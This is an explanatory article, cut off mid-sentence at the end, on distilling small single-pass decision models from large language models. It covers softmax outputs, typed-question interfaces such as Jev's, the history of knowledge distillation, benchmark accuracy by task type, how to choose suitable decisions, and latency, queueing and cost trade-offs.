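# Distilling small, fast decision models from large language models, and judging when to rely on them

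## What a distilled decision model is and where the practice came from

A distilled decision model is a small neural network trained to reproduce a much larger language model's judgements on one narrow question. It takes in a case, such as an email or a request for approval, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers rather than text. Ordinary software then acts on those probabilities. Researchers call the larger model the teacher and the smaller one the student, and distillation means training the student on the teacher's outputs. Teams do this mostly because the large model, though it may judge well, is slow and expensive to run when the same question comes up millions of times.

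### One ticket, handled twice

A support desk has four teams: billing, technical, sales and a catch-all called "other". A customer writes that they were charged twice for a subscription and want a refund today. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) starts with a message like this and the obvious way to handle it, which is to ask a large language model to name the team in JSON, a text format that programs can parse.

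The large model's software first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then runs them all through the layers of the network in what is called a forward pass. The pass produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the network's vocabulary, which typically has a hundred thousand or more. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next. Even a reply as short as a team name inside a pair of braces takes several passes. Later passes reuse most of the earlier computation, but they must run one after another, and a model that reasons before it answers may first generate hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning.

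The program ends up with a piece of text. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) calls this arrangement indirect because the developer has to phrase the decision as a prompt, parse the answer out of the reply and pay for every generated token, and usually gets no reliable probability for the answer. If the answer is "billing", for example, the program usually has no reliable way to tell how close "technical" came.

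The student gets the same ticket and does one forward pass. Its output is four logits, one per team. Suppose they are 5 for billing, 1 for technical, 0 for sales and −1 for other. Softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The four exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7, 1.0 and 0.4. Dividing each by their sum, 152.5, gives probabilities of 0.973, 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002. The desk's software can send the ticket to billing if the highest probability is above a threshold, and to a person otherwise.

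There are two common ways to get four logits from a network originally built for language. One is to add a head, a small extra layer with one output per answer. *Benchmarking System One Models for Time-Series Decision Making* (2026) illustrates this with BERT, a text-reading network from 2018 that many classifiers are built on. The other is to keep the language model's own output layer. The prompt labels the teams A, B, C and D, and the software compares only the logits of those four letters. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of open models, covers both methods. Some of its models use single-token answer codes, while the Decision 1.0 and 2.0 models from the vLLM Semantic Router project add a head to versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models.

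To make the student, the developers collect old tickets and have the teacher judge them. If they keep only the team the teacher chooses for each ticket, they have hard labels; if they keep the teacher's probability for each of the four teams, they have soft labels. Training then adjusts the student's parameters until its output resembles the teacher's. The student usually starts as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, run and retrain under the terms of its licence, because developers cannot freely retrain a model they can reach only through another company's servers. The teacher can be a model of that kind, because the developers need only its answers.

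The student copies the teacher's judgement, including its faults. If the teacher sends every question about tax invoices to sales, a student that copies it accurately will too. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, warns that commercial decision models can likewise inherit mistakes from the larger models their makers use to train or evaluate them.

### Three things that go by the name of fast thinking

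Since September 2026, vendors and bloggers have used "System One", "fast thinking" and "decision model" almost interchangeably for systems that differ in ways that matter when weighing the evidence.

The support desk's student model does only one task. It is trained to choose among the desk's four teams, so if the desk opens a fifth, someone has to collect new labels and retrain it. The advantage is that the student is trained on thousands of the desk's own tickets and only has to be good at this task.

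A general decision model receives the case, the question and the possible answers in each request. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines it as a model that, given a state *s* (the case), a question *q* and a set of options *O* from the caller, returns a probability distribution over *O* from a single forward pass, without generating text. Its answer is the option with the highest probability. Adding a fifth team takes one more line in the request. But the model may never have seen a ticket from this desk, so it relies on the request's description of each team. The best known example is Jev, a hosted model from the company TypeSafe AI, whose weights and training data are not public.

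A developer can also use an ordinary large language model with its reasoning switched off. The model's parameters are unchanged and it could still write an essay, but the developer has it answer immediately, or reads the logits of the option letters without generating any text. In one set-up in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, the prompt ends just after an empty thinking block, where the model would normally have written out its reasoning. As a control, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* scores two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, by their option probabilities on the same requests that went to Jev.

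General decision models differ less from language models with reasoning turned off than the marketing suggests. *What Can't Jev Decide?* tests 23 open configurations with Jev's interface. Most of them are Qwen models with further training on decision data, but several released projects wrap an unmodified language model or read its option letters, so they differ from it only in packaging. General decision models differ more clearly from students trained for one task, which limits how much of the 2026 literature applies to those students, since most of it concerns general models. Jev's error rate on someone else's benchmark is weak evidence about a student trained on 20,000 of the desk's own tickets, and a good result for such a student is little evidence about Jev. Whether Jev had a teacher in the sense used here is not public.

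### Typed questions

General decision models share a common form of request. The caller sends a state, as plain text or JSON, and one or more questions, each with a declared type that fixes the form of the answer. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev lists three types. A Choice picks from named options, a Score places the state on an ordered scale, and a Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. "Noul" is short for Bernoulli, the name of the probability distribution for yes-or-no outcomes, according to Willison's *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026). Jev 1.14 later added a fourth type, Box, which, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), returns the coordinates of a rectangle around a target in an image.

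Ollama (2026), which makes software for running models on one's own machine, published a worked example using Nimble, an open general model with 9 billion parameters. The ticket resembles the one above, and the request contains three questions. The team is a Choice among three options, and the model returned 0.985 for billing, 0.012 for technical and 0.003 for other. Whether the customer explicitly asks for a refund is a Noul, and the model returned 0.997. Urgency is a Score with three levels, and the model returned 0.378 for "routine", 0.429 for "soon" and 0.193 for "urgent".

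The model spread its probability over all three urgency levels, but the response condenses this to a score of 0.815, the average level when routine counts as 0, soon as 1 and urgent as 2. Read alone, the score looks like a fairly definite "soon", though a split between "routine" and "urgent" with nothing in between could have produced the same average. The response therefore includes a separate confidence value, which is 0.046 for urgency and 0.922 for the team. Both values match one minus the ratio of the distribution's entropy (a standard measure of how spread out it is) to the largest entropy possible with three options. The confidence therefore measures how concentrated the probabilities are and adds no new information. Checking whether concentrated answers are also right is a matter of calibration and requires labelled cases.

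One request can contain several questions. TypeSafe AI promises that Jev evaluates each of them in isolation against the same state, so the wording of the refund question should not affect the routing. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* notes that the documentation doesn't specify whether the questions share a forward pass. In that study's own implementation of one open design, the questions share a prompt. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) assumes that a single-pass network has all the questions in its context before it answers any, and by default sends each question in a separate request. A team that bundles questions for an open model would benefit from checking whether the answers change when it asks them separately.

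### System 1 and System 2

The terms System 1 and System 2 come from psychology. Daniel Kahneman popularised the distinction in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), where System 1 is quick, automatic and intuitive, and System 2 is slow, effortful and deliberate. TypeSafe took the term System 1 for its product category. Roitman (2026) extends the distinction to large language models in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calling them "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text token by token and can write out chains of reasoning.

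Applied to software, the terms describe how long the answer takes and whether the model writes out any reasoning first. They do not imply that the software shares a mechanism with human intuition. *Understanding System One*, an anonymous online explainer, says that it illustrates a software workflow and is "not a model of the brain". The terms also don't correspond neatly to model size, since a large language model that answers "billing" straight away has written out no more reasoning than the student has.

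The analogy is somewhat useful as a rule of thumb for choosing questions. TypeSafe AI advises developers to ask for "gut-check" judgments that a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds, and to break anything harder into parts whose answers their own code combines. Willison prefers the plainer name "decision models", which describes what the models return.

### From model compression to Jev

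The practice is about twenty years old and did not begin with language models. In the early 2000s, the most accurate classifiers were ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, which were too large and slow for many uses. In *Model Compression* (2006), Cristian Bucila, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil used an ensemble to label a large amount of artificial data, then trained one compact neural network on those labels, usually with little loss of accuracy.

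Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their main argument was for soft labels, which contain information about how classes resemble each other. For example, a teacher might give a picture of a car a small chance of being a lorry and a far smaller chance of being a carrot, whereas a hard label would only identify it as a car. In one experiment, they removed every image of the digit 3 from the student's training data. After a correction to a single parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits carried enough information about what a 3 looks like.

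From about 2023, teams began using language models to label training data. That year, Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than crowd workers on most of their tasks, judged against trained annotators, at less than a third of a US cent per label. Previously, a team that wanted a classifier for its own tickets had to pay people to label thousands of examples or already have an accurate model for the job. Now it could write instructions for a general model and have a training set by the next day, so ordinary software teams could attempt distillation for a single narrow task.

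Jev opened in early access on 15 September 2026. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, presented it as a new class of model, with a new architecture and a training method named Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Mukkunnoth (2026), in *I Built Non-Autoregressive Decision Models with RL a Year Ago*, disputes the claim to novelty, pointing to his own paper and open weights from March 2025 for a model that predicted how likely a sales conversation was to end in a sale. Both models had predecessors. One-pass text classifiers were routine by 2019, when Wenpeng Yin, Jamaal Hay and Dan Roth were already testing classifiers on labels absent from their training. Jev seems to have added breadth, with one hosted model for almost any short question, and an interface simple enough for others to copy.

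Other developers soon copied it. Kev, a set of Qwen-based recreations in three sizes, appeared within a week, and Willison singled it out from many others. On 29 September, Ollama added Bespoke Labs' Nimble and Together AI's experimental Tev1, the latter in sizes of 4 billion and 0.8 billion parameters. *Introducing Strands Decider 2B* (Nonato de Paula, 2026) announced a small open-source model for local development on 1 October. Clef is part of the same wave of models.

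Large companies began offering hosted services. Willison (2026), in *Release*, noted on 6 October that OpenAI's new Decisions API had the same three question types as Jev and also accepted images. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced general availability on 22 October. OpenAI describes the service as "built with" its GPT-6 Luna model, which could mean a retrained Luna or Luna with its reasoning turned off. Microsoft-Decision-1 was available by 13 October. According to Smith, Microsoft made it by further training the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B for single-pass scoring.

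### Whether such a model can hallucinate

In the launch post, Almeida wrote that Jev "*can't* hallucinate", and Mukkunnoth makes the same claim for Laya, his open general decision model. The claim is true in the sense that the software fixes the possible answers before the network runs, so the model cannot send the ticket to a department that does not exist, and its reply cannot contain an invented refund policy or broken JSON. This is convenient for a program that has to act on the result, but developers can also force an ordinary language model to keep to a fixed format.

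But people who worry about hallucination mostly worry about confident falsehoods, and a valid output format doesn't prevent those. A student model that gives "technical" a probability of 0.97 for the double charge has returned a well-formed wrong answer. Almeida argues more broadly that Jev's probabilities are calibrated, so a doubtful answer should come with a low probability. If that held on every input, "can't hallucinate" would be a forgivable exaggeration.

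Mukkunnoth's own measurements show that the output format does not rule out confident error. He ran Laya's English version on a benchmark in 51 languages with 20 possible answers per question, where guessing would get 5% right. On 100 questions in Khmer it got none right, with a mean confidence of 0.952. Its mean confidence was at least 0.885 in every language, including those where it was useless. Laya is much smaller than most of its rivals and its vocabulary was made for English, so the result does not show that Jev or a student trained on Khmer tickets would do the same.

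Part of the trouble is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each of the four logits in the ticket example gives −5, −9, −10 and −11 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, with billing still at 0.973. The probabilities must also add up to one, so the model divides all of the probability among the teams even when a message belongs to none of them. This is why *Understanding System One* requires an option such as "other" or "insufficient information" in the answer set. The model can choose that option for a message that fits no team, provided it has been trained to do so.

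A decision model gives no explanation that might reveal when its answer is wrong. Willison calls this a step further towards the black box, because a language model can at least explain its decision, though the explanation may be unreliable, while Jev gives none. When he had Jev score each city in the San Francisco Bay Area on the question "Good city?", it ranked Cupertino highest and East Palo Alto lowest, and the scores didn't show what in the input or the training had produced that order.

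## Choosing a decision that a small model can take over

A support desk makes many judgements besides routing, such as whether a customer should get a refund, whether a message is a threat to cancel and how to word the reply. A small model can take over only some of these. A decision is a good candidate if it has a fixed set of possible answers, the input contains all the evidence needed, the policy behind it has stopped changing and it occurs often. It should also leave some trace that later shows whether the answer was right. Few decisions meet every condition perfectly, and each unmet condition causes a different problem.

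### The conditions, and what goes wrong without them

A student gets a case wrong whenever the right answer is not on its list. In *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge*, Martella, Martella and colleagues (2026) asked 26 small language models to match records from sensors and city services to a catalogue of standard data formats. The catalogue in the prompt lacked the subjects of 30 of the 228 test records, so no model could get those fully right. Models can still make mistakes when the list includes an "other" option. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, a group at the University of Bonn gave Jev 150 customer intents plus an out-of-scope option. Jev chose that option for 77.6% of the requests that fitted no intent and assigned the rest to one of the 150 intents.

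Missing evidence is harder to notice, especially if the teacher could look it up while labelling. Suppose the refund decision depends on the order date, which is stored in another database. A student given only the email cannot learn the rule, and training will push it towards guessing from whatever correlates with refunds, such as the customer's tone.

Sometimes the input contains all the facts, but the model has to work out what follows from them. The Bonn group tested this with FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice with holes in it and may slip sideways on any move. Jev received the map and the slipping rules, and reached the goal in 13.4% of 500 games, compared with 74.8% for the optimal policy. It chose right or down, towards the goal, on all but two of its 4,354 moves, though on about half of them an optimal move was left or up. Describing the strategy in the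 request did not fix this. The failure largely disappeared only when each option listed the squares where the move could land. For the support desk, this suggests doing the date arithmetic in code and giving the student "bought 41 days ago, limit 30 days" rather than two dates.

When a policy changes, the training labels become outdated. If a manager decides that duplicate charges now go to the technical team, someone can update a large model by editing one sentence in its prompt. The student will keep sending duplicate charges to billing until the team relabels old tickets under the new rule, retrains the student and checks the result. If the training data includes tickets labeled before and after the change, similar tickets carry different labels and the student learns to split its probability between them. Rosenblat (2026), in *When Smaller Models Win*, reports a remark by Raffi Krikorian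 of Mozilla that generic models make particular sense early in a company's life, when it is still defining the problem. A general decision model can also serve during that period.

Volume matters because labelling, training and checking cost about the same whether the student handles a thousand cases or ten million. Slow models are also acceptable for rare decisions. Martella and colleagues consider up to three seconds per record acceptable for registering new devices, which happens once per device.

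Finally, the team needs a way to learn which decisions were right. Without one, it can only measure how often the small model agrees with the teacher, and it will not find the cases where both are wrong. Ticket routing provides some evidence, since a ticket that billing passes on to another team was probably misrouted. Approval decisions provide evidence only about the approved requests, because nobody sees how a refused request would have turned out unless the team lets a few through or has people review a sample. The evidence can also be too noisy to use. One of the Bonn datasets takes its emotion labels from the hashtags on tweets, and Jev matched 58.5% of them. That figure alone doesn't show how often Jev misclassified the tweet and how often the hashtag was misleading.

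### Accuracy by kind of decision

The broadest comparison so far, *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), covers 92,125 questions in 105 tasks from 268 public sources, along with 138 interactive environments such as web shops, games and coding tasks. It compares 30 models: ten general decision models, 13 open language models read at the answer token, and seven closed language models that wrote their probabilities out as text. The correct answers came from the original sources, where they had been determined by running tests, asking experts or waiting for events to happen.

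On the 78,362 questions that ask for a judgement about a given input, with no sequence of actions, the best decision models were Decision-2.0-Vega-27B at 73.0% and Jev at 72.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before it answers, reached 81.1%. The gap varies a great deal with the kind of decision:

| Kind of decision | Vega-27B (%) | Jev 1.13 (%) | Opus 5.5 (%) | Opus's lead over the better of the two (points) |
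|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 43.8 | 44.1 | 61.6 | 17.5 |
| Code | 68.9 | 65.9 | 82.0 | 13.1 |
| Structured data, tables and logs | 83.0 | 78.7 | 95.2 | 12.2 |
| Subjective judgements | 68.0 | 69.7 | 79.6 | 9.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 80.0 | 81.9 | 91.6 | 9.7 |
| Judging other models' output | 68.4 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 9.4 |
| Professional domains | 70.0 | 70.6 | 79.5 | 8.9 |
| Routing and orchestration | 66.5 | 64.5 | 72.3 | 5.8 |
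| Text classification | 75.1 | 73.0 | 79.7 | 4.6 |
| Dialogue | 73.5 | 73.2 | 76.5 | 3.0 |
| Retrieval and ranking | 76.7 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 1.8 |
| Batch filtering and grouping | 77.1 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 0.6 |
| Safety and moderation | 85.1 | 86.7 | 86.2 | −0.5 |

Opus's lead is small on tasks that mostly require recognising something in the text, and large on those that require tracing code or comparing rows of a table. Reasoning may not account for the whole difference, since Opus may also be a stronger model. A cleaner test is to compare one model with and without reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 70.2% to 75.6% when Chen and colleagues allowed it up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. A score of about 73% doesn't require a decision model, since Gemma-4-31B, an ordinary language model read at the answer token, scored 73.9%.

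Forecasting was the hardest category for most models. In one task, the model must predict which of three energy commodities will rise most in price over 90 days, and the input doesn't contain the answer. OpenAI's Decisions API did best among the decision models, at 48.3%.

Sequences of decisions went much worse for the small models. Chen and colleagues measured success across 127 of the environments, where each action changes what the model sees next. Gemma-4-31B succeeded most often, at 32.9%, with Vega-27B at 26.5% and Jev at 17.4%. The four small decision models, which have between 0.4 and 8 billion parameters, reached at most 3.1%. Accuracy on single steps did not predict these results well. Vega-27B, Jev and Qwen3.5-9B all scored 67.8% on recorded steps, yet Qwen3.5-9B completed only 5.7% of the tasks. (Vega-27B and Jev left about 13% of the step questions unanswered, which counted as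 errors, so their step scores may understate them.)

Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate. If a task requires 20 correct steps, 95% accuracy per step gives a success rate of $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. The Bonn group saw another problem when Jev attempted text-based household tasks. It completed 35.1% of them, and 44.7% of its steps repeated one of the previous two steps with the same result, although the request listed everything it had already tried. So a small model is a better candidate for making one judgement inside an agent, while ordinary code keeps track of what has happened, than for running the whole loop.

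### Where Jev is strong and weak

The Bonn evaluation tested one model, Jev, in more detail, using 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets, with one fixed template per dataset and no worked examples. Jev did best when the answer depended on the gist of a short text in a widely spoken language. It scored 96.5% on the sentiment of film reviews, 99.6% on identifying languages and 91.3% on yes-or-no questions about a passage. It beat Qwen3.8-27B on 27 of the 37 datasets, mostly by small margins.

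Jev was less accurate when the categories were similar. It chose the right one of 77 overlapping banking intents 79.7% of the time, and the right one of five sentiment grades 57.9% of the time. Accuracy varied more with language. On a reading test in 122 language varieties, where guessing would score 25%, Jev scored 97.2% in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde.

The worst result was on legal judgement. Jev had to say whether clauses from German consumer contracts were void under German law, and only 4.9% were. A model that called every clause valid would be right 95.1% of the time, so the researchers used F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged clauses that really are void) and recall *R* (the share of void clauses that the model flags):

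$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Jev scored 0.204, while flagging every clause would score about 0.093. Its predictions therefore carry some signal, but far too little to rely on, and moving the threshold didn't help. The input includes the clause but not the law that decides the case.

Some of the high scores also need caution. Jev scored 94.3% on the calculation-heavy subjects of MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, which is higher than its score on the other subjects. Both open models did worse on the calculation-heavy subjects, as one would expect of models that answer without writing out intermediate steps. The researchers think Jev's training data probably included the questions, though they could not confirm it. Many of the sources in *System1-Arena* are also public and several years old.

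### From general models to a student trained for one task

Neither study trained a student on its test tasks, so their results are a better guide to a student's performance on some tasks than on others. A student can probably improve most on a general model when the categories are fine-grained. Much of the difficulty with the 77 banking intents comes from where one bank drew the boundaries between them, which thousands of labelled examples convey far better than short descriptions do.

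*System1-Arena*, which lists several decision models beside the language models they came from, offers some indirect support for this. Further training on general decision data added 2.9 points to Qwen3.8-27B, 5.6 to Qwen3.5-9B and 11.0 to the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. The smallest model gained most but still reached only 50.3%. Training can also do harm, since CLM, made from Qwen3-8B, scored 17.8 points below that model.

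Other weaknesses are likely to carry over to the student. It cannot recover evidence that its input lacks, and it will reproduce a teacher's errors in reading Fulfulde. On FrozenLake, Jev and both open models chose moves little better than at random, which suggests that the difficulty is working out consequences in a single pass. A trained student might do well on such a task if the same situations keep recurring, but it would be unwise to count on that.

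Jev's good results are the least likely to carry over to the student, because Jev, whose size is not public, may be much larger. The best use of a general decision model at this stage is to test it on a few hundred of the desk's own labelled tickets. If it is accurate enough, the desk may not need to train a model.

### Trying the cheap methods first

The same labelled tickets can test much simpler methods. Martella and colleagues compared their 26 language models with TF-IDF, a decades-old way of matching texts by their words. In its simplest form, it gives a word *t* in a text *d* the weight

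$$w(t,d) = \mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,\log\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)}$$

where tf is how often the word appears in that text, *N* is the number of texts and df is how many of them contain the word. Common words therefore count for little. The program turns each record and each catalogue entry into a list of such weights and picks the entry whose list points in the most similar direction.

TF-IDF, a word-matching method with no neural network, named the right data format for 81.6% of the records, against 80.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, which the researchers present as the best language model. TF-IDF took 0.12 milliseconds per record on an ordinary processor, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 312 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, about 2,600 times as long. However, the study's breakdown of outcomes shows that another model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, named the right format for 192 of 228 records, or 84.2%, so TF-IDF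 came close to the best of the 26 language models but did not beat it.

It did so well because the input often contained almost the exact answer. A weather record might contain the field "type: WeatherObserved", which is also the name of its catalogue entry. Adding official descriptions to the catalogue entries lowered accuracy to 74.6%, since the extra words made the names count for less in the match. Martella and colleagues expect language models to be worth their cost when the input and the catalogue use different words, for example because a vendor uses its own field names or another language. For device types that are already documented, they recommend hand-written mapping rules over either method.

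A support desk could start by always choosing the most common team, then try a list of keywords, then a simple classifier trained on TF-IDF weights with the same labels the student would get. The keywords "refund" and "charged twice" alone may identify a large share of billing tickets. Comparison with a simple rule can also show that a result is unimpressive. In the Bonn group's blackjack test, Jev won 42.6% of 5,000 hands, the same share as a rule that takes a card only when it cannot go over 21, even though Jev chose the optimal action much more often (90.0% against 68.6%).

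### The argument over small models in agents

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that small models should be the normal choice for software agents, which mostly use language models for a few repetitive jobs. Because long prompts restrict a general-purpose model to a small part of its abilities, they expect a small model trained for that part to do as well for much less money. They call a model small if it runs on a common consumer device at a practical speed for one user, which in 2025 included most models under 10 billion parameters. They add that a team can log its calls to the large model and use them to train the replacement, if it is allowed to keep the data. In a letter that NVIDIA published alongside the paper, Alexei Novikov gives another reason to use small models: many financial institutions cannot send personal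 data or business secrets to an outside model at all.

Belcak and colleagues also raise the main objection, that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation at any given language task because it understands language and the world better. Much of their evidence for small models doesn't answer this objection, since it compares recent small models with older large ones. The Decision 2.0 family allows a more direct comparison. Its accuracy on the non-agentic questions in *System1-Arena* rises from 50.3% at 0.6 billion parameters to 65.1% at 4 billion and 73.0% at 27 billion. But the gap depends on the task. The 4-billion model is 2.7 points behind the largest on batch filtering and grouping, and 11.3 points behind on safety and moderation. A team therefore has to measure the gap on its own decision, where it may be small enough to accept.

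The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also favours small models by default, but keeps large ones for reasoning over several linked facts, for long documents and for safety-critical judgement. A safety-critical question can be difficult even if it has only two possible answers.

In medicine, too, a narrow question can be hard to answer. In *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, Yang and Lee (2026) had three small language models answer yes-or-no questions about rare diseases, such as whether a disease involves tremor, using text retrieved for each question. The models' disease–symptom pairs scored an F1 of 0.29 to 0.52 against expert annotations. Finding the true pairs remained difficult even when the researchers fixed the lists of diseases and symptoms in advance.

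This is weaker evidence against a trained student than it first appears, because Yang and Lee prompted their models and did not train them on the task. The models may also have lacked information they needed. Yang and Lee kept a symptom if its name appeared anywhere in the collection of disease descriptions, so the description of a particular disease may not mention it. A team can check for missing information before collecting labels by giving a knowledgeable person a few dozen cases with exactly the input the student would see. If that person keeps asking to look something up, the input needs more work.

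## Working out the latency and cost

Once a support desk has picked a decision for a student model to make, it can estimate the savings before training the model. The time saved depends mostly on how much text the current model writes. The money saved depends on how many decisions the desk makes, how long each input is and what the alternative costs.

### Where the time goes

The time between sending a case and getting the answer back, called latency, has four main parts:

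$$T \approx T_{\text{network}} + T_{\text{queue}} + n_{\text{in}}\,t_{\text{read}} + n_{\text{out}}\,t_{\text{write}}$$

Here $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, and $t_{\text{read}}$ and $t_{\text{write}}$ are the times to read and write each token. Reading is faster per token because the model processes the whole input in a single forward pass.

*Replacing Large Language Models with Jev Decision Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed two ways of getting answers from the same weights. The task was to turn a plain-English request for a computing job into four fields for a scheduler, such as the job's type and urgency. On an H100, a data-centre graphics card, Qwen3.5-4B took a median of 0.774 seconds to write the fields as about 30 tokens of JSON. SemIf, an open decision model that reads its answers out of the same weights without writing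 anything, took 0.124 seconds. With eight fields, the JSON grew to 63 tokens and took 1.52 seconds, so each extra token added about 23 milliseconds.

Reading a token took far less time than writing one. When the researchers padded the requests with irrelevant text to 16,384 tokens, the JSON version took 0.78 seconds longer and SemIf took 1.04 seconds longer, or roughly 0.05 to 0.06 milliseconds per token. Writing one token therefore took about as long as reading 400. Both versions handled one request at a time on general-purpose software, and a tuned server would read and write faster.

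This is why a student that writes out its reasoning takes seconds. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter student to decide which caregivers a home-care agency should contact about a shift and to write out its reasoning. The student's median latency was 2.9 seconds, against 7.1 seconds for its teacher, GPT-5.4-nano. Before training, the student took 14.9 seconds, presumably because it wrote much more. A 4-billion-parameter student was only slightly faster, at 2.6 seconds.

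Models that return only probabilities usually answer in tens to hundreds of milliseconds. In *System1-Arena*, Chen and colleagues measured 21 to 105 milliseconds for open language models whose probabilities were read at the answer token on an idle graphics card, and 41 to 228 milliseconds for decision models run the same way. The hosted language models, which wrote their probabilities as text, took 1.3 to 6.7 seconds.

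Dropping the reason would not be enough to bring the home-care student into that range. The amount of training data implies inputs of about 29,000 tokens, and just reading an input that long would take nearly two seconds at SemIf's speed. Shortening the inputs would also help, as would prompt caching, in which the server saves its work on opening text that many cases share.

### The median and the slow cases

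Half of all requests finish within the median latency, and 95% finish within the 95th percentile, or p95. Two systems can have similar medians but very different p95s. On short requests in the scheduling study, the hosted language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a median of 0.38 seconds and Jev had a median of 0.27 seconds, a difference few people would notice. At p95, DeepSeek took 1.05 seconds and Jev took 0.38. At the 99th percentile, DeepSeek took 4.9 seconds and Jev took 0.54.

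If a person is waiting, p95 matters more than the median. Someone who handles 60 tickets a day will wait longer than p95 about three times a day. Slow cases matter even more when a screen can't load until several decisions finish. If ten decisions run at once and their delays are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds p95 is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. The home-care agency may need up to 1,000 decisions for one shift, so up to about 50 of them would take longer than the student's p95 of 4.3 seconds.

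A control loop has a deadline, so the useful figure is the share of decisions that miss it. Li and colleagues simulated the jobs and gave each request half a second from arrival to finished work. With Jev, 89.0% of requests finished on time with every field correct, compared with 37.7% with DeepSeek and none with two slower language models. With a four-second deadline, DeepSeek reached 98.7%, because it had enough time and makes fewer mistakes than Jev. For tickets sorted overnight, neither percentile matters much, so the desk can choose a model based on accuracy and cost.

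### Queues

Waiting time depends on how busy the hardware is. If requests arrive at random and one server takes a constant time *s* for each, the mean wait before processing starts is

$$W = \frac{\rho\, s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the utilisation, the share of time the server is busy. At 50% utilisation the average request waits half as long as it takes to process; at 90% it waits four and a half times as long. High utilisation makes a dedicated server cheap per decision, but it also makes the server slow to respond. Servers that process requests in batches follow a different formula but face the same conflict.

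Latency on an idle machine can also be a poor guide to capacity. At 0.12 seconds per request, SemIf should manage about eight requests a second. But at two requests a second, it answered only 8.7% correctly within two seconds, although it gets 64% of such requests right when there is no deadline. Li and colleagues attribute this to one graphics card serving four request slots in turn, but that does not fully account for the shortfall. A desk should therefore test its student at the rate tickets actually arrive, including the Monday-morning peak.

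Calls to hosted models can queue on the customer's side. The same experiment allowed four calls at a time, and DeepSeek's success rate fell from 98.3% at four requests a second to 60.3% at eight and 9.3% at sixteen. Jev's stayed between 90.7% and 95.3%. More slots would probably have helped the language models, so the result partly reflects the test's limit. Customers still pay for late answers, so DeepSeek's fees per 1,000 jobs completed on time rose from $0.115 at one request a second to $0.58 at sixteen, while Jev's stayed below $0.04.

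If inputs are repeated exactly, the software can store each decision and look it up. With eight recurring requests, this cache answered about nine in ten calls or more and reduced the hosted models' median response time to under a tenth of a second, which removed most of Jev's advantage. The support desk would gain little from a cache because customers rarely write identical emails.

### Speed belongs to the deployment

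Latency depends on the hardware a model runs on and the network used to reach it. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, a separate study of decisions inside software agents, Li (2026) ran the open model Laya on two machines. Its median latency was 31 milliseconds on an RTX 2080 Ti, an older gaming graphics card, and 200 milliseconds on the processor of an Apple M4, a chip used in laptops. Jev took 325 milliseconds from one client location and 83 from another.

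Jev was ten times slower than Laya or more than twice as fast, depending on which pair of numbers is compared. The first version of the study reported the tenfold difference as a finding, but Li later withdrew it because it reflected one network path. A student model on the desk's own servers avoids the network trip to an outside provider, but it may be limited to the hardware already there.

### When the world moves on

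Most tests of game-playing and driving models pause the simulation while the model decides. *System1-Arena* has a real-time mode, used for Atari games, the shooter Doom, driving and a drone, in which the simulation keeps running. Each model has a fixed delay equal to its median latency, rounded to 10 milliseconds, during which the simulator repeats the model's previous action. If one simulator step lasts 33 milliseconds, a model with a latency of 300 milliseconds acts on a picture that is nine steps old.

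The design makes speed part of performance, but the published results do not show how much speed helped. Chen and colleagues report separate real-time scores only for Jev, and they give no paused run of the same environments for comparison. Jev got through the roundabout in 70% of attempts and the intersection in 30%, but never succeeded at highway driving or the drone course. It lost every game of Pong 21–0, which may be due to the delay or to poor play regardless of delay. The real-time mode also uses a fixed delay, so it leaves out the occasional slow response, which could matter more than the median on a real road. The half-second deadline in the scheduling study is better evidence that speed can decide the outcome, at least for simple requests.

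### When a dedicated student is cheaper

A hosted teacher charges for each decision, whereas a rented graphics card costs the same every hour whether or not it has work. If a student costs $c_{\text{full}}$ per decision when the card is always busy, it costs $c_{\text{full}}/u$ when the card is busy a fraction *u* of the time. It becomes cheaper than a teacher that charges $c_T$ when

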